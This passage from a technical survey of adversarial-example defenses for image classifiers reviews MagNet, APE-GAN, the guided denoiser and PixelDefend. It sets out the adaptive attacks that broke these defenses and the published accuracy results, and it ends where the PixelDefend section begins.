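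Carlini and Wagner also allowed for differences between their copies and the real system. They set κ to 1 and chose detector thresholds that rejected 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected only 0.1%. An image that passed the stricter detectors was more likely to pass the real ones. The attack took 10,000 gradient steps, with a binary search for c and d.

The table shows results for the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. Distortion is the mean L2 distance.

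| Dataset | Success, no defense | Distortion, no defense | Success, MagNet | Distortion, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.64 | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet thus increased the distortion needed for an attack by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, but prevented almost no attacks. These attacks also had a harder goal than Meng and Chen's, which succeeded if they produced any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner didn't tune the number of autoencoders, the confidence or the thresholds, and expected tuning to reduce the distortion further.

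The attacker's additional work was modest because MagNet's autoencoders are tiny and, in the gray-box setting, the attacker already knows the training data and procedure. Each gradient step does take more computation, because the image has to pass through many autoencoders.

An adversarial image fitted to enough autoencoders usually works against a new one trained the same way, much as a classifier fitted to enough examples usually works on new examples from the same source. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard technique for attacking random defenses, expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many draws of the defense's random numbers. Carlini and Wagner did something similar, but produced the draws by training more autoencoders themselves. They recommended that anyone claiming gray-box security attack a copy of the specific defense, because an attacker who lacks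 its parameters can still do better than transferring images from an unprotected classifier.

### Where the cipher analogy fails

Meng and Chen had stated the condition for their analogy to a cipher, which is secure only if no attack is better than trying every key. MagNet had a better attack because its keys, the autoencoders, were not independent. With a good cipher, a wrong key gives no useful information about the right one. MagNet's autoencoders had different weights, but they were trained on the same images for the same task, and they all passed their output to the same classifier, which the attacker knew. They evidently also shared many weaknesses, so an attacker who studied some of them learned a great deal about the rest.

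MagNet followed Kerckhoffs' principle, since only the parameters had to stay secret. But the security this secrecy provides depends on how much adversarial examples differ from one weight setting to the next, so the number of possible settings overstates it.

Later defenses used explicit keys. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defense with a secret transformation that doesn't depend on the training data, and considers only attackers who lack the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds different polynomial functions into convolutional networks as keys, so that adversarial examples made for one copy should fail on a copy with a different key. Its designers accept that someone with access to a protected copy can still attack that copy by observing its inputs and outputs.

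*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) addresses the kind of transfer attack that defeated MagNet. Its researchers tried 100,000 random keys and found none that could usefully replace the secret one. Because models with different keys might still have similar decision boundaries, they also trained ten surrogate models with keys of the attacker's choosing. A key must also withstand attacks that don't rely on guessing it. According to *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defense.

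### An attack that ignores the defense

Lu and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker could often defeat MagNet without knowing that it existed. They used the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

minimize c · h(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

After each gradient step, EAD restores the original value of every pixel that has changed by β or less and reduces larger changes by β. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. Lu and colleagues credit this for the attack's better transfer.

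They crafted adversarial images against an undefended classifier, then submitted them to the same classifier protected by MagNet. At its best setting, EAD succeeded on 90.2% of MNIST images and 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack succeeded on only 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images. These figures come from their retrained, weaker version of MagNet.

The successful EAD images had larger L2 distortions, averaging 2.80 on MNIST compared with 1.48 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison is rough because the averages cover only successful images and because some published L1 distortions are smaller than the matching L2 distortions, which is impossible if both use the same units.

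Larger autoencoders had helped MagNet against the L2 attack but made it more vulnerable to EAD. With 256 filters per layer instead of 3, EAD's best success rate rose to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Adding two divergence detectors to the original MNIST version reduced EAD's best success rate to 55.6%. Training the autoencoders on absolute instead of squared errors also left them vulnerable.

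Lu and colleagues tested one trained MagNet at a time, without randomly choosing among several autoencoders. But their attack doesn't use information about the autoencoder, so hiding which one is in use would probably not have helped much.

### Later work on random and diverse defenses

A random choice has a limited effect even when the members of a collection are as different as possible. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved general bounds for systems that pick one of M classifiers at random. If an attacker can fool each member individually on every image, robust accuracy is at most 1 − 1/M, because the attacker can always target the member that the defender picks most often, which is used at least 1/M of the time.

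Each of MagNet's autoencoders, combined with the classifier, counts as one member of the ensemble. If an attacker can always fool each of eight members individually, choosing among them at random gives at most 87.5% robust accuracy, and only if no allowed perturbation fools two of them at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that this condition is very difficult to meet in practice because adversarial examples transfer between members. Random choice helped when the members were already robust. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one classifier trained on adversarial examples had 48.7% robust accuracy, and a random choice among four reached 52.1%.

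Such systems are also hard to test. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples. Suppose one perturbation fools the first of two linear classifiers and a different one fools the second. Following the average gradient may lead to a point between them that fools neither. The system then appears perfectly robust, although either perturbation would succeed half the time. Their attack goes through the classifiers one by one and keeps a change only if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They tested it on a published two-classifier defense whose robust accuracy had seemed about 15 points higher than that of a single adversarially trained classifier. The attack reduced the defense's robust accuracy to below that of the single classifier.

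*PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) returns to random purifiers for a narrower purpose, defending against query-based attacks. In these attacks, the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and improves an adversarial image by submitting variants and observing the outputs. PuriDefense divides each image into patches and assigns a randomly chosen purifier to each, which makes the outputs inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, after 2,500 queries of a strong query-based attack, accuracy was 67.8% with PuriDefense and 2.1% with a single fixed purifier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 84.1%. All five attacks tested were query-based, so the results don't show how well PuriDefense would resist an attacker who trains copies of the purifiers, as Carlini and Wagner did.

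Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether different purifiers share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, they attacked one purifier, a short diffusion process with three denoising steps, and tested the resulting images on eight others: two smoothing filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 throughout, and the L∞ budget was 4/255.

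Without any attack, the eight systems mislabeled about 7% of the images on average. PGD against the bare classifier raised this to about 16%. The attack through the surrogate purifier, which took 2.3 minutes per image, raised it to about 79%, with individual results from 58.0% to 96.2%. Wang and colleagues warn that switching among purifiers at random may therefore fail. These purifiers differ far more from one another than MagNet's autoencoders, which shared an architecture, but Wang and colleagues did not test autoencoders or random switching.

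Transfer depended on the choice of surrogate. Images made against a simple averaging filter succeeded almost every time against the smoothing filters, but only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers. An attacker without a good surrogate may therefore fail, but MagNet's gray-box attacker knows how to build a very close one.

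## APE-GAN: a generator trained to remove perturbations

MagNet's autoencoders learn only from normal images. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017), short for adversarial perturbation elimination with a GAN, instead trained its purifier on adversarial examples, each paired with the clean image it came from. Shen, Jin and colleagues published their code and trained models and invited others to break the defense. Carlini and Wagner broke it later that year, in the same paper as their attack on MagNet.

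### A generator that takes an image as input

A standard GAN's generator starts from a random latent code, and any image that passes for a real one will do. APE-GAN's generator G takes an attacked image x′ and has to return one particular image, the clean original x. The MNIST version has two convolutional layers that each halve the image's width and height, then two more that restore the original size. Purifying an image takes a single pass through G. (Defense-GAN, a later system, keeps the standard kind of generator and searches for a suitable latent code for each image.)

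In a standard GAN, the short latent code confines the outputs to a low-dimensional surface. APE-GAN has no such limit, so only training pushes its outputs toward natural images. At its narrowest point, the MNIST generator holds 128 values at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 6,272 numbers, which is eight times the number of pixels in the image.

The generator's loss combines two terms:

L = 0.7 · L_pixel + 0.3 · L_adv

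L_pixel is the mean squared difference between the pixels of x and those of G(x′), and it keeps the output close to the original. On its own it tends to produce blurry images, which a classifier may mislabel, as *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* notes. L_adv is the sum of 1 − log D(G(x′)) over the training images, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is clean. It falls as the output becomes harder to tell from a clean image.

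The discriminator learns to separate clean images from the generator's outputs by maximizing log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(x′))). The paper prints the last term as log D(G(x′)), presumably by mistake, since that would reward the discriminator for scoring every image as clean. Neither network's loss uses the image's label, so training does not directly reward the generator for outputs that the classifier labels correctly.

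All the training examples came from FGSM, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet. FGSM needs a classifier's gradients, but that classifier need not be the one the defense will protect, and Shen and colleagues placed the same generator in front of several classifiers. Since FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, the generator trained on perturbations of only one size and one general texture for each dataset.

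### Results against oblivious attacks

The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier mislabeled, with and without APE-GAN. APE-GAN has no detector to reject images, so these are ordinary error rates, unlike MagNet's scores. L-BFGS is the optimization attack from Szegedy et al. (2013). JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, repeatedly changes the pixels that most affect the output, so it alters only a few.

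| Dataset and defense | No attack | FGSM | L-BFGS | DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defense | 0.8 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, APE-GAN | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 38.6 | 27.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, no defense | 9.9 | 77.8 | 92.7 | 98.3 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
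| CIFAR-10, APE-GAN | 10.3 | 26.4 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, no defense | 22.9 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, APE-GAN | 24.0 | 40.1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 29.4 | 26.1 | 27.0 |

Some columns use different classifiers, which affects comparisons between them. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the Carlini-Wagner columns mislabeled 20.2% of clean images, so an error rate of 30.5% is only about ten points higher. On ImageNet, APE-GAN brought the error under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to within about three points of the classifier's error on clean images. It also did little harm when there was no attack.

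The MNIST errors were much higher for the two attacks that change few pixels, JSMA and the L0 attack. This may be because the generator was trained on FGSM examples, which don't contain perturbations of that kind. Training on a stronger attack doesn't seem to help much. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, a version of APE-GAN trained on PGD examples had an MNIST error rate of 8.8% against untargeted PGD and 36.5% against JSMA. The ImageNet results don't fit this explanation, since the error was higher under FGSM than under the L0 attack.

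The error also rose with the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, it was 2.8% at the training budget of 0.3 and 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 26.4% at the training budget of 0.1 to 55.9% at 0.3. But on ImageNet, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the error by only 2.3 points.

Shen and colleagues described their setting as white-box, by which they meant that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. But they computed every attack in the table on the bare classifier, so all the attacks were oblivious to the defense. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, complain that many papers also report results for oblivious attacks while claiming white-box security.

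### Attacking the generator and the classifier together

Carlini and Wagner hadn't planned to attack APE-GAN, but included it because it resembled MagNet. They needed no new method. The generator is an ordinary differentiable network, so they put it inside the loss of their existing L2 attack:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(G(x′))ᵢ − Z(G(x′))ₜ , 0 )

The only change is that the logits Z come from the purified image G(x′) instead of x′. The attack uses gradient descent to search for a small change to the input that makes the classifier label the purified image as t. Carlini and Wagner used the published APE-GAN code and chose test images and target labels as they had for MagNet.

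| Dataset | Success, no defense | Mean L2 distortion, no defense | Success, APE-GAN | Mean L2 distortion, APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 100% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 100% | 0.72 |

APE-GAN increased the necessary distortion by 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. Even with that increase, the CIFAR-10 perturbation was tiny. Its L2 distance of 0.72, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, is about 0.013 per value, or roughly three gray levels out of 255.

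The attacker here knows the generator's parameters, unlike MagNet's gray-box attacker. But Shen and colleagues never proposed keeping the parameters secret, and had published trained models.

Gu and Rigazio (2014) had already found this weakness in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST images back into clean ones, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors, even on images made against classifiers other than the one used in its training. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, the combination was easier to fool than the classifier alone. The attack needed only about half the distortion, for example 0.038 instead of 0.095 in their normalized units for a convolutional network. They suggested that the autoencoder had additional blind spots because its training did not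 take the classification task into account, which is also true of APE-GAN's generator.

### How a purifier can enlarge a perturbation

To find out why APE-GAN failed, Carlini and Wagner measured the distance between attacked images and the originals before and after purification. The average was 4.3 before and 5.8 after, so the generator had increased the distance by about a third. It also made faint lines that the attack had drawn on an image more pronounced. Carlini and Wagner don't specify the dataset or units for these distances, which are larger than the mean distortions in their results, so only the ratio is informative.

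A linear approximation shows how this can happen. For a small perturbation δ,

G(x + δ) − x ≈ [G(x) − x] + Jδ

where J is the matrix of the generator's derivatives at x. The bracketed part is the error that G makes on the clean image, and Jδ is the perturbation as it comes out of the generator. Training on FGSM examples gives G a reason to make Jδ small for FGSM perturbations, but says nothing about most other directions. If J stretches some of those directions, an attacker can use them to turn a small change in the input into a larger change at the classifier. APE-GAN barely affected accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the bracketed part was modest and that most of the increase came from Jδ.

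Exact projection onto a flat surface can't increase the distance from the original image, because it only removes part of the perturbation. Projection onto a curved surface can, but at most by a factor of two. If the original image x lies on the surface, the nearest point to the attacked image x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so by the triangle inequality it is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. APE-GAN's increase of a third is within that limit, so it doesn't rule out projection, but it shows that a purified image can be farther from the original than the attacked image was.

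Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, tested APE-GAN and two other purifiers with adaptive attacks and found a larger increase in distance from the original images. The average L1 distance was 7.51 for the attacked images and 18.68 for the purified ones, though they don't say which purifier produced these figures.

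They also found that APE-GAN can lower a classifier's robust accuracy. They trained it on PGD examples and placed it in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had themselves been trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Against an adaptive PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, one classifier had 43.3% robust accuracy alone and 27.4% with APE-GAN. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, adding APE-GAN lowered another classifier's robust accuracy from 44.1% to 16.4%.

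The original tests had hinted at this. When Shen and colleagues put APE-GAN in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the error against FGSM at the perturbation size used in training rose from 12.2% to 23.7%. Against a two-step version of the attack, adding APE-GAN lowered the error from 72.6% to 26.5%, and they recommended combining the two defenses.

However, a purifier can move images farther from the originals and still provide some robustness, as diffusion purifiers do. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that a standard diffusion model increased the average L2 distance of PGD images from the CIFAR-10 originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The distance also grew for images with random noise. Most of the movement comes from the random numbers the model draws, which alter the image in ways unrelated to the attack. When Liu and Wei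 fixed those numbers, the purifier shrank a cluster of nearby images from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. In the approximation above, a diffusion purifier has a large error on clean images but a J that mostly shrinks perturbations, which matters more for robustness.

### Learning to undo one attack

Training on FGSM examples taught the generator to remove FGSM perturbations and others that can be removed the same way, including the Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbations in the oblivious tests, which it had never seen. This is a modest achievement, because perturbations made without regard to a purifier are easy to disrupt. Gu and Rigazio found that an autoencoder trained only to remove random noise corrected adversarial images almost as well as one trained on adversarial examples.

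Zhou and colleagues trace the failure partly to APE-GAN's training examples, which its designers computed in advance against the classifier alone, so the generator never encountered a perturbation aimed at itself. When Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-GAN on examples made against the generator and classifier together, robust accuracy improved, but the purifier still did harm. They then designed a new purifier with an additional loss for its own vulnerability. The classifier that had scored 43.3% against PGD on its own scored 41.7% with the new purifier, which therefore did little damage but still didn't help.

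Results are better when the classifier has no robustness of its own. Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder on new PGD examples at every step, generated against the current autoencoder and classifier together. On MNIST it kept 94.8% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack, compared with 1.3% for a denoiser trained on pre-generated examples. On CIFAR-10 it reached 43.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 63.5%. Under the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.2%. That attack sets no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the figure doesn't show how large a change it needed, but training against L∞ perturbations clearly hadn't prevented L2 ones. This kind of training also typically takes 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

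Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, returned to APE-GAN's idea with a newer kind of generative model, which learns to move an attacked image in small steps along a straight path to its clean counterpart. Unlike APE-GAN's designers, they varied the attack's strength during training. On CIFAR-10, the version trained on PGD examples had 96.0% clean accuracy and 92.2% accuracy under oblivious PGD, but only 1.2% under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

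The choice of training attack mattered even in the oblivious tests. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a version trained on Carlini-Wagner examples had 75.5% accuracy against that attack but 28.7% against PGD. The version trained on PGD had 52.9% accuracy against PGD and 66.7% against Carlini-Wagner, which it hadn't seen. Collaert and colleagues suggest that the generator learns a more general correction from PGD because its perturbations are larger and more widely spread.

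Another version was trained without adversarial examples. It adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was slightly lower against oblivious PGD, at 88.8%, but under the strongest adaptive attack it averaged 43.1% over ten attempts per image. Accuracy under that attack was 21.9% if any error in the ten attempts counts as a success for the attacker. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because this version also draws new random numbers each time it runs, which makes it harder to attack.

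## The high-level representation guided denoiser

APE-GAN's generator learned mainly to match the clean image pixel by pixel. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues found that a purified image can closely match the original and still fool the classifier. They therefore trained their purifier, a denoiser, so that what the classifier computes from the purified image matches what it computes from the clean one. The denoiser won a large public competition in 2017, but a standard attack reduced its accuracy to zero in 2018.

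### Predicting the perturbation

Liao and colleagues worked on ImageNet photographs with the Inception v3 classifier. They first tried a convolutional autoencoder, which lost so much detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

They replaced it with a U-Net. Like an autoencoder, a U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, but it also has connections that carry information from each shrinking stage directly to the enlarging stage of the same resolution. Fine detail therefore doesn't have to pass through the narrow middle of the network. Their U-Net also outputs an estimate d(x′) of the perturbation, which the system subtracts from the attacked image x′:

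x̂ = x′ − d(x′)

The network can easily preserve a clean photograph because it only has to output values near zero. With the U-Net, accuracy on clean photographs was 75.3%.

### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues first trained the U-Net to minimize ‖x̂ − x‖₁, the L1 distance between the denoised image and the clean one. On images attacked with an L∞ budget of 16/255, it reduced the average of this distance from 0.0437 to 0.0164. But the classifier labeled only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. With the autoencoder, the average distance was more than twice as large, at 0.0360, but accuracy was 36.7%.

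The U-Net changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, almost as much as the error it left in attacked ones, but this lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.4 points. The error left in attacked images must therefore have been more harmful because of its kind rather than its size.

To see what happened to it, Liao and colleagues measured the relative error at each layer l of the classifier,

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

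where f_l(x) is the output of layer l for image x. They averaged it over 30 attacked images. The denoised images entered the classifier with much less error than the attacked ones, but the error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to that of attacked images with no denoising, and much larger than the error caused by random noise. Liao and colleagues call this growth error amplification.

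Another measurement helps explain this. They plotted the perturbation the U-Net predicted for each pixel against the true one and fitted a line, whose slope was below 1. The U-Net was subtracting a weakened copy of the perturbation, so part of what remained still pointed in the attacker's chosen direction. Unlike random noise, this kind of error adds up inside the classifier.

### Training on the classifier's outputs

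The remedy was to measure the error inside the classifier instead of in the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed and only the denoiser changes. Liao and colleagues tried three variants of this idea:

- The feature guided denoiser compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer.
- The logits guided denoiser compares the logits.
- The class label guided denoiser replaces the comparison with the ordinary classification loss on x̂. It needs the true labels of the training images, which the other two don't.

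The new loss penalizes errors left in the image according to how much they change the classifier's representation f_l. Let r = x̂ − x be the error, and let A be the matrix of derivatives of f_l at x. For small r, the new loss is about ‖Ar‖₁, while the pixel loss is ‖r‖₁.

The measurements fit this account. With the logits guided denoiser, the error at the classifier's top layer fell to about the level caused by random noise. In pixel space, however, the denoised images were farther from the originals than the attacked images were. The fitted line now had a slope above 1, and the predictions were scattered widely around it. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes part of the attacker's perturbation and adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

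This is quite different from projecting onto the data manifold, because the loss only requires the output to produce the right response in one classifier, not to look like a natural image.

### Training data and results

The training set started with 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class. Liao and colleagues attacked each one in seven ways, using FGSM or BIM (with two, four or eight steps) against three classifiers, separately or together. This produced 210,000 adversarial images with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The set was much more varied than APE-GAN's, which contained only FGSM examples at a single budget.

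The paper compares the denoisers with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on adversarial examples made against several models. That method took about 200 passes through 1.2 million images, or about 240 million image presentations. The denoiser needed fewer than 30 passes through its 210,000 images, or fewer than 6.3 million presentations.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 10,000 test photographs. The first two attack columns cover attacks computed on Inception v3, alone or together with other models. The next two cover attacks computed on Inception v4, which was not used in training.

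| Defense | No attack | Inception v3, 4/255 | Inception v3, 16/255 | Inception v4, 4/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Feature guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logits guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
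| Class label guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

With the same network and data, changing the loss raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% in the case where the pixel-trained U-Net did worst. But every test attack was either FGSM or four-step BIM, and the denoiser had trained on both. Only the photographs and, in the last two columns, the attacked classifier were new.

The denoiser also worked for a classifier it hadn't been trained with. Liao and colleagues placed the logits guided denoiser for Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. Under the attacks at 16/255 that used Inception v3, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. They also trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy under the same kind of attack was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a denoiser, so the denoiser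 had evidently learned more about the perturbations than about the objects in the pictures.

### First place in the NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organized a competition on adversarial attacks and defenses for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Teams submitted attack and defense programs. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, then ran every defense on the resulting images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe the rules in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). For each batch of 100 photographs, the organizers drew an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. The attackers didn't know which defenses they would face and couldn't query them, so they had to produce images likely to fool classifiers in general.

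Liao's team came first among 107 defenses. Its program scored 95.3% in average accuracy over all attacks, compared with 92.4% for the runner-up, and took less than half as long to run. The entry was more elaborate than the system in the table above. It averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own feature guided denoiser. Two of the four had already undergone ensemble adversarial training, so we can't tell from the result how much the denoisers contributed.

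The organizers also computed each defense's worst-case accuracy, which is its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The winning entry's was 11.8%. The highest was 53.6%, achieved by the entry in 24th place, which averaged 87.2%. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted toward the average, so the attack that reduced the winner to 11.8% lowered its average by only about 0.6 points.

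### The end-to-end attack

The denoiser paper appeared at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the denoiser using the code and trained model that Liao and colleagues had released. The denoiser is differentiable and uses no random numbers, so they could treat the denoiser and classifier as one network and run ordinary PGD on it.

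Athalye and Carlini's attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255, the smaller of the two budgets in Liao and colleagues' tests, where the logits guided denoiser had kept 75.2%. They also chose a random wrong label for each image and made the system output that label every time. Pixel Deflection, the other defense in their note, took slightly more work to attack because it replaces random pixels with nearby ones, a step with no useful gradient. They used BPDA for this step and reached 97% targeted success.

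The adversarial examples used to train the guided denoiser, like those used to train APE-GAN, all targeted undefended classifiers. Nothing in training therefore made ‖Ar‖₁ small for perturbations that target the denoiser and classifier together.

Zhou and colleagues retrained the guided denoiser on adversarial examples made against the denoiser and classifier together. Much as with APE-GAN, the retrained denoiser resisted adaptive attacks better, but adding it to an adversarially trained classifier could still make the classifier less robust.

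### The dispute over oblivious attacks

Liao and colleagues had described their defense as robust to white-box attacks. They called an attack white-box if the attacker computed it on the classifier being defended, whether or not the attacker knew about the denoiser. They conceded in a footnote that these attacks should be called oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terminology. They also argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, which makes defenses against black-box attacks more desirable.

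Athalye and Carlini replied that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful." Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, solely to show that some defenses failed even against it. Many earlier defenses passed this test, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. In their usage, a black-box attacker may know which defense is running and lack only its parameters. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

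The competition gives Liao and colleagues some support, because the winning entry did well on average against attackers who had good reason to expect defenses. Kurakin and colleagues, who include the winning team, conclude that denoising can be effective in practice in the black-box case. But the entry's worst-case score was low even though the attackers could not tailor their programs to it. An attacker who knew the design could have trained a similar denoiser and attacked through it, much as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet.

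Since then, the denoiser has lost much of its protection even against oblivious attackers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on an unprotected ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested the images on other systems. Basic iterative FGSM fooled the guided denoiser on 5.9% of images. A version with momentum, which Liao's team had used to win the competition's two attack tracks, fooled it on 17.9%. A newer attack called GRA fooled it on 73.6%, compared with 81.9% for an undefended Inception v3. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the success rate rose much less, from 39.7% for basic iterative FGSM to 49.7% for GRA. The denoiser is now used mainly as a target for testing new transfer attacks, and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) includes it among five widely used defenses for this purpose.

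### Trained denoisers since 2025

Researchers still propose purifiers based on oblivious tests. In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) combine a transformer-based denoiser with a classifier retrained on its outputs. The denoiser processes an image's fine detail separately, because they found that attacks corrupt it most. On CIFAR-10, the system had 83.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 92.1% for the undefended classifier on clean images. They report no attack computed through the denoiser. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) also tests a purifier, called EditorClean, without using gradients through it. EditorClean scored 65.6% on attacked ImageNet images and 69.0% on clean ones.

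Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, defend this choice by calling the non-adaptive attack a practical setting. Their purifier, MAEP, is an autoencoder that learns to rebuild a clean image from an attacked one with half of its patches hidden. With MAEP, accuracy on ImageNet was 73.9% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 78.0% on clean images. MAEP's loss compares only pixels, so a denoiser trained this way can work despite error amplification, at least under oblivious attack.

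On CIFAR-100, MAEP's accuracy was higher on attacked images (76.2%) than on clean ones (73.7%). Chen and Lu suggest that such purifiers mainly learn the mapping from attacked images to clean ones. If so, part of the accuracy on attacked images comes from recognizing perturbations made against a classifier without the purifier, which an adaptive attacker wouldn't use.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on neural networks built for image compression. These networks encode an image compactly and then decode it, which may discard a perturbation. Some are trained only to stay close to the original image. Others are also trained for realism, meaning their outputs as a group should be hard to distinguish from natural photographs. The realistic ones fill in plausible detail where compression has removed it, such as leaf texture.

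Räber and colleagues ran PGD through the compression network and the classifier together. They also tried BPDA, training a U-Net to imitate the compression network and supply the gradients. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the most effective attack on each network. HiFiC is the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, while CRDR and MRIC have adjustable realism.

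| Compression network | Realism | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HiFiC | High | 11.8 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| CRDR | Low | 16.3 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| CRDR | High | 34.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| MRIC | Low | 26.7 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| MRIC | High | 39.0 | 21.1 | 6.4 |

At every budget, the more realistic version of each network kept more accuracy. These networks are deterministic, so randomness can't explain the difference, and Räber and colleagues found no sign of misleading gradients when they checked for them. This gives some support to the original idea behind projection, that a purifier's output should stay among natural images. The guided denoiser's loss doesn't require this.

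The figures may still be too high, because Räber and colleagues generally used only ten PGD steps and tested MRIC with PGD alone. They also call for attacks better suited to realistic outputs. The best result at 4/255 is not far below the 44.2% that *NADD* (2026) reports for a diffusion purifier on ImageNet at the same perturbation limit, though the attacks differ.

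## PixelDefend: moving an image towards higher probability

PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2018, uses PixelCNN to change a suspect image so that it becomes more probable. It trains only on clean images, as MagNet does, whereas Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser on adversarial images. PixelDefend also does not use the classifier.

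If adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions, as Song and colleagues hypothesize, that would also explain why these images often fool more than one classifier. Classifiers trained on the same images all lack examples from those regions, so they are all likely to make mistakes there. Song and colleagues compare this to training a classifier on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

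### The probability of an image

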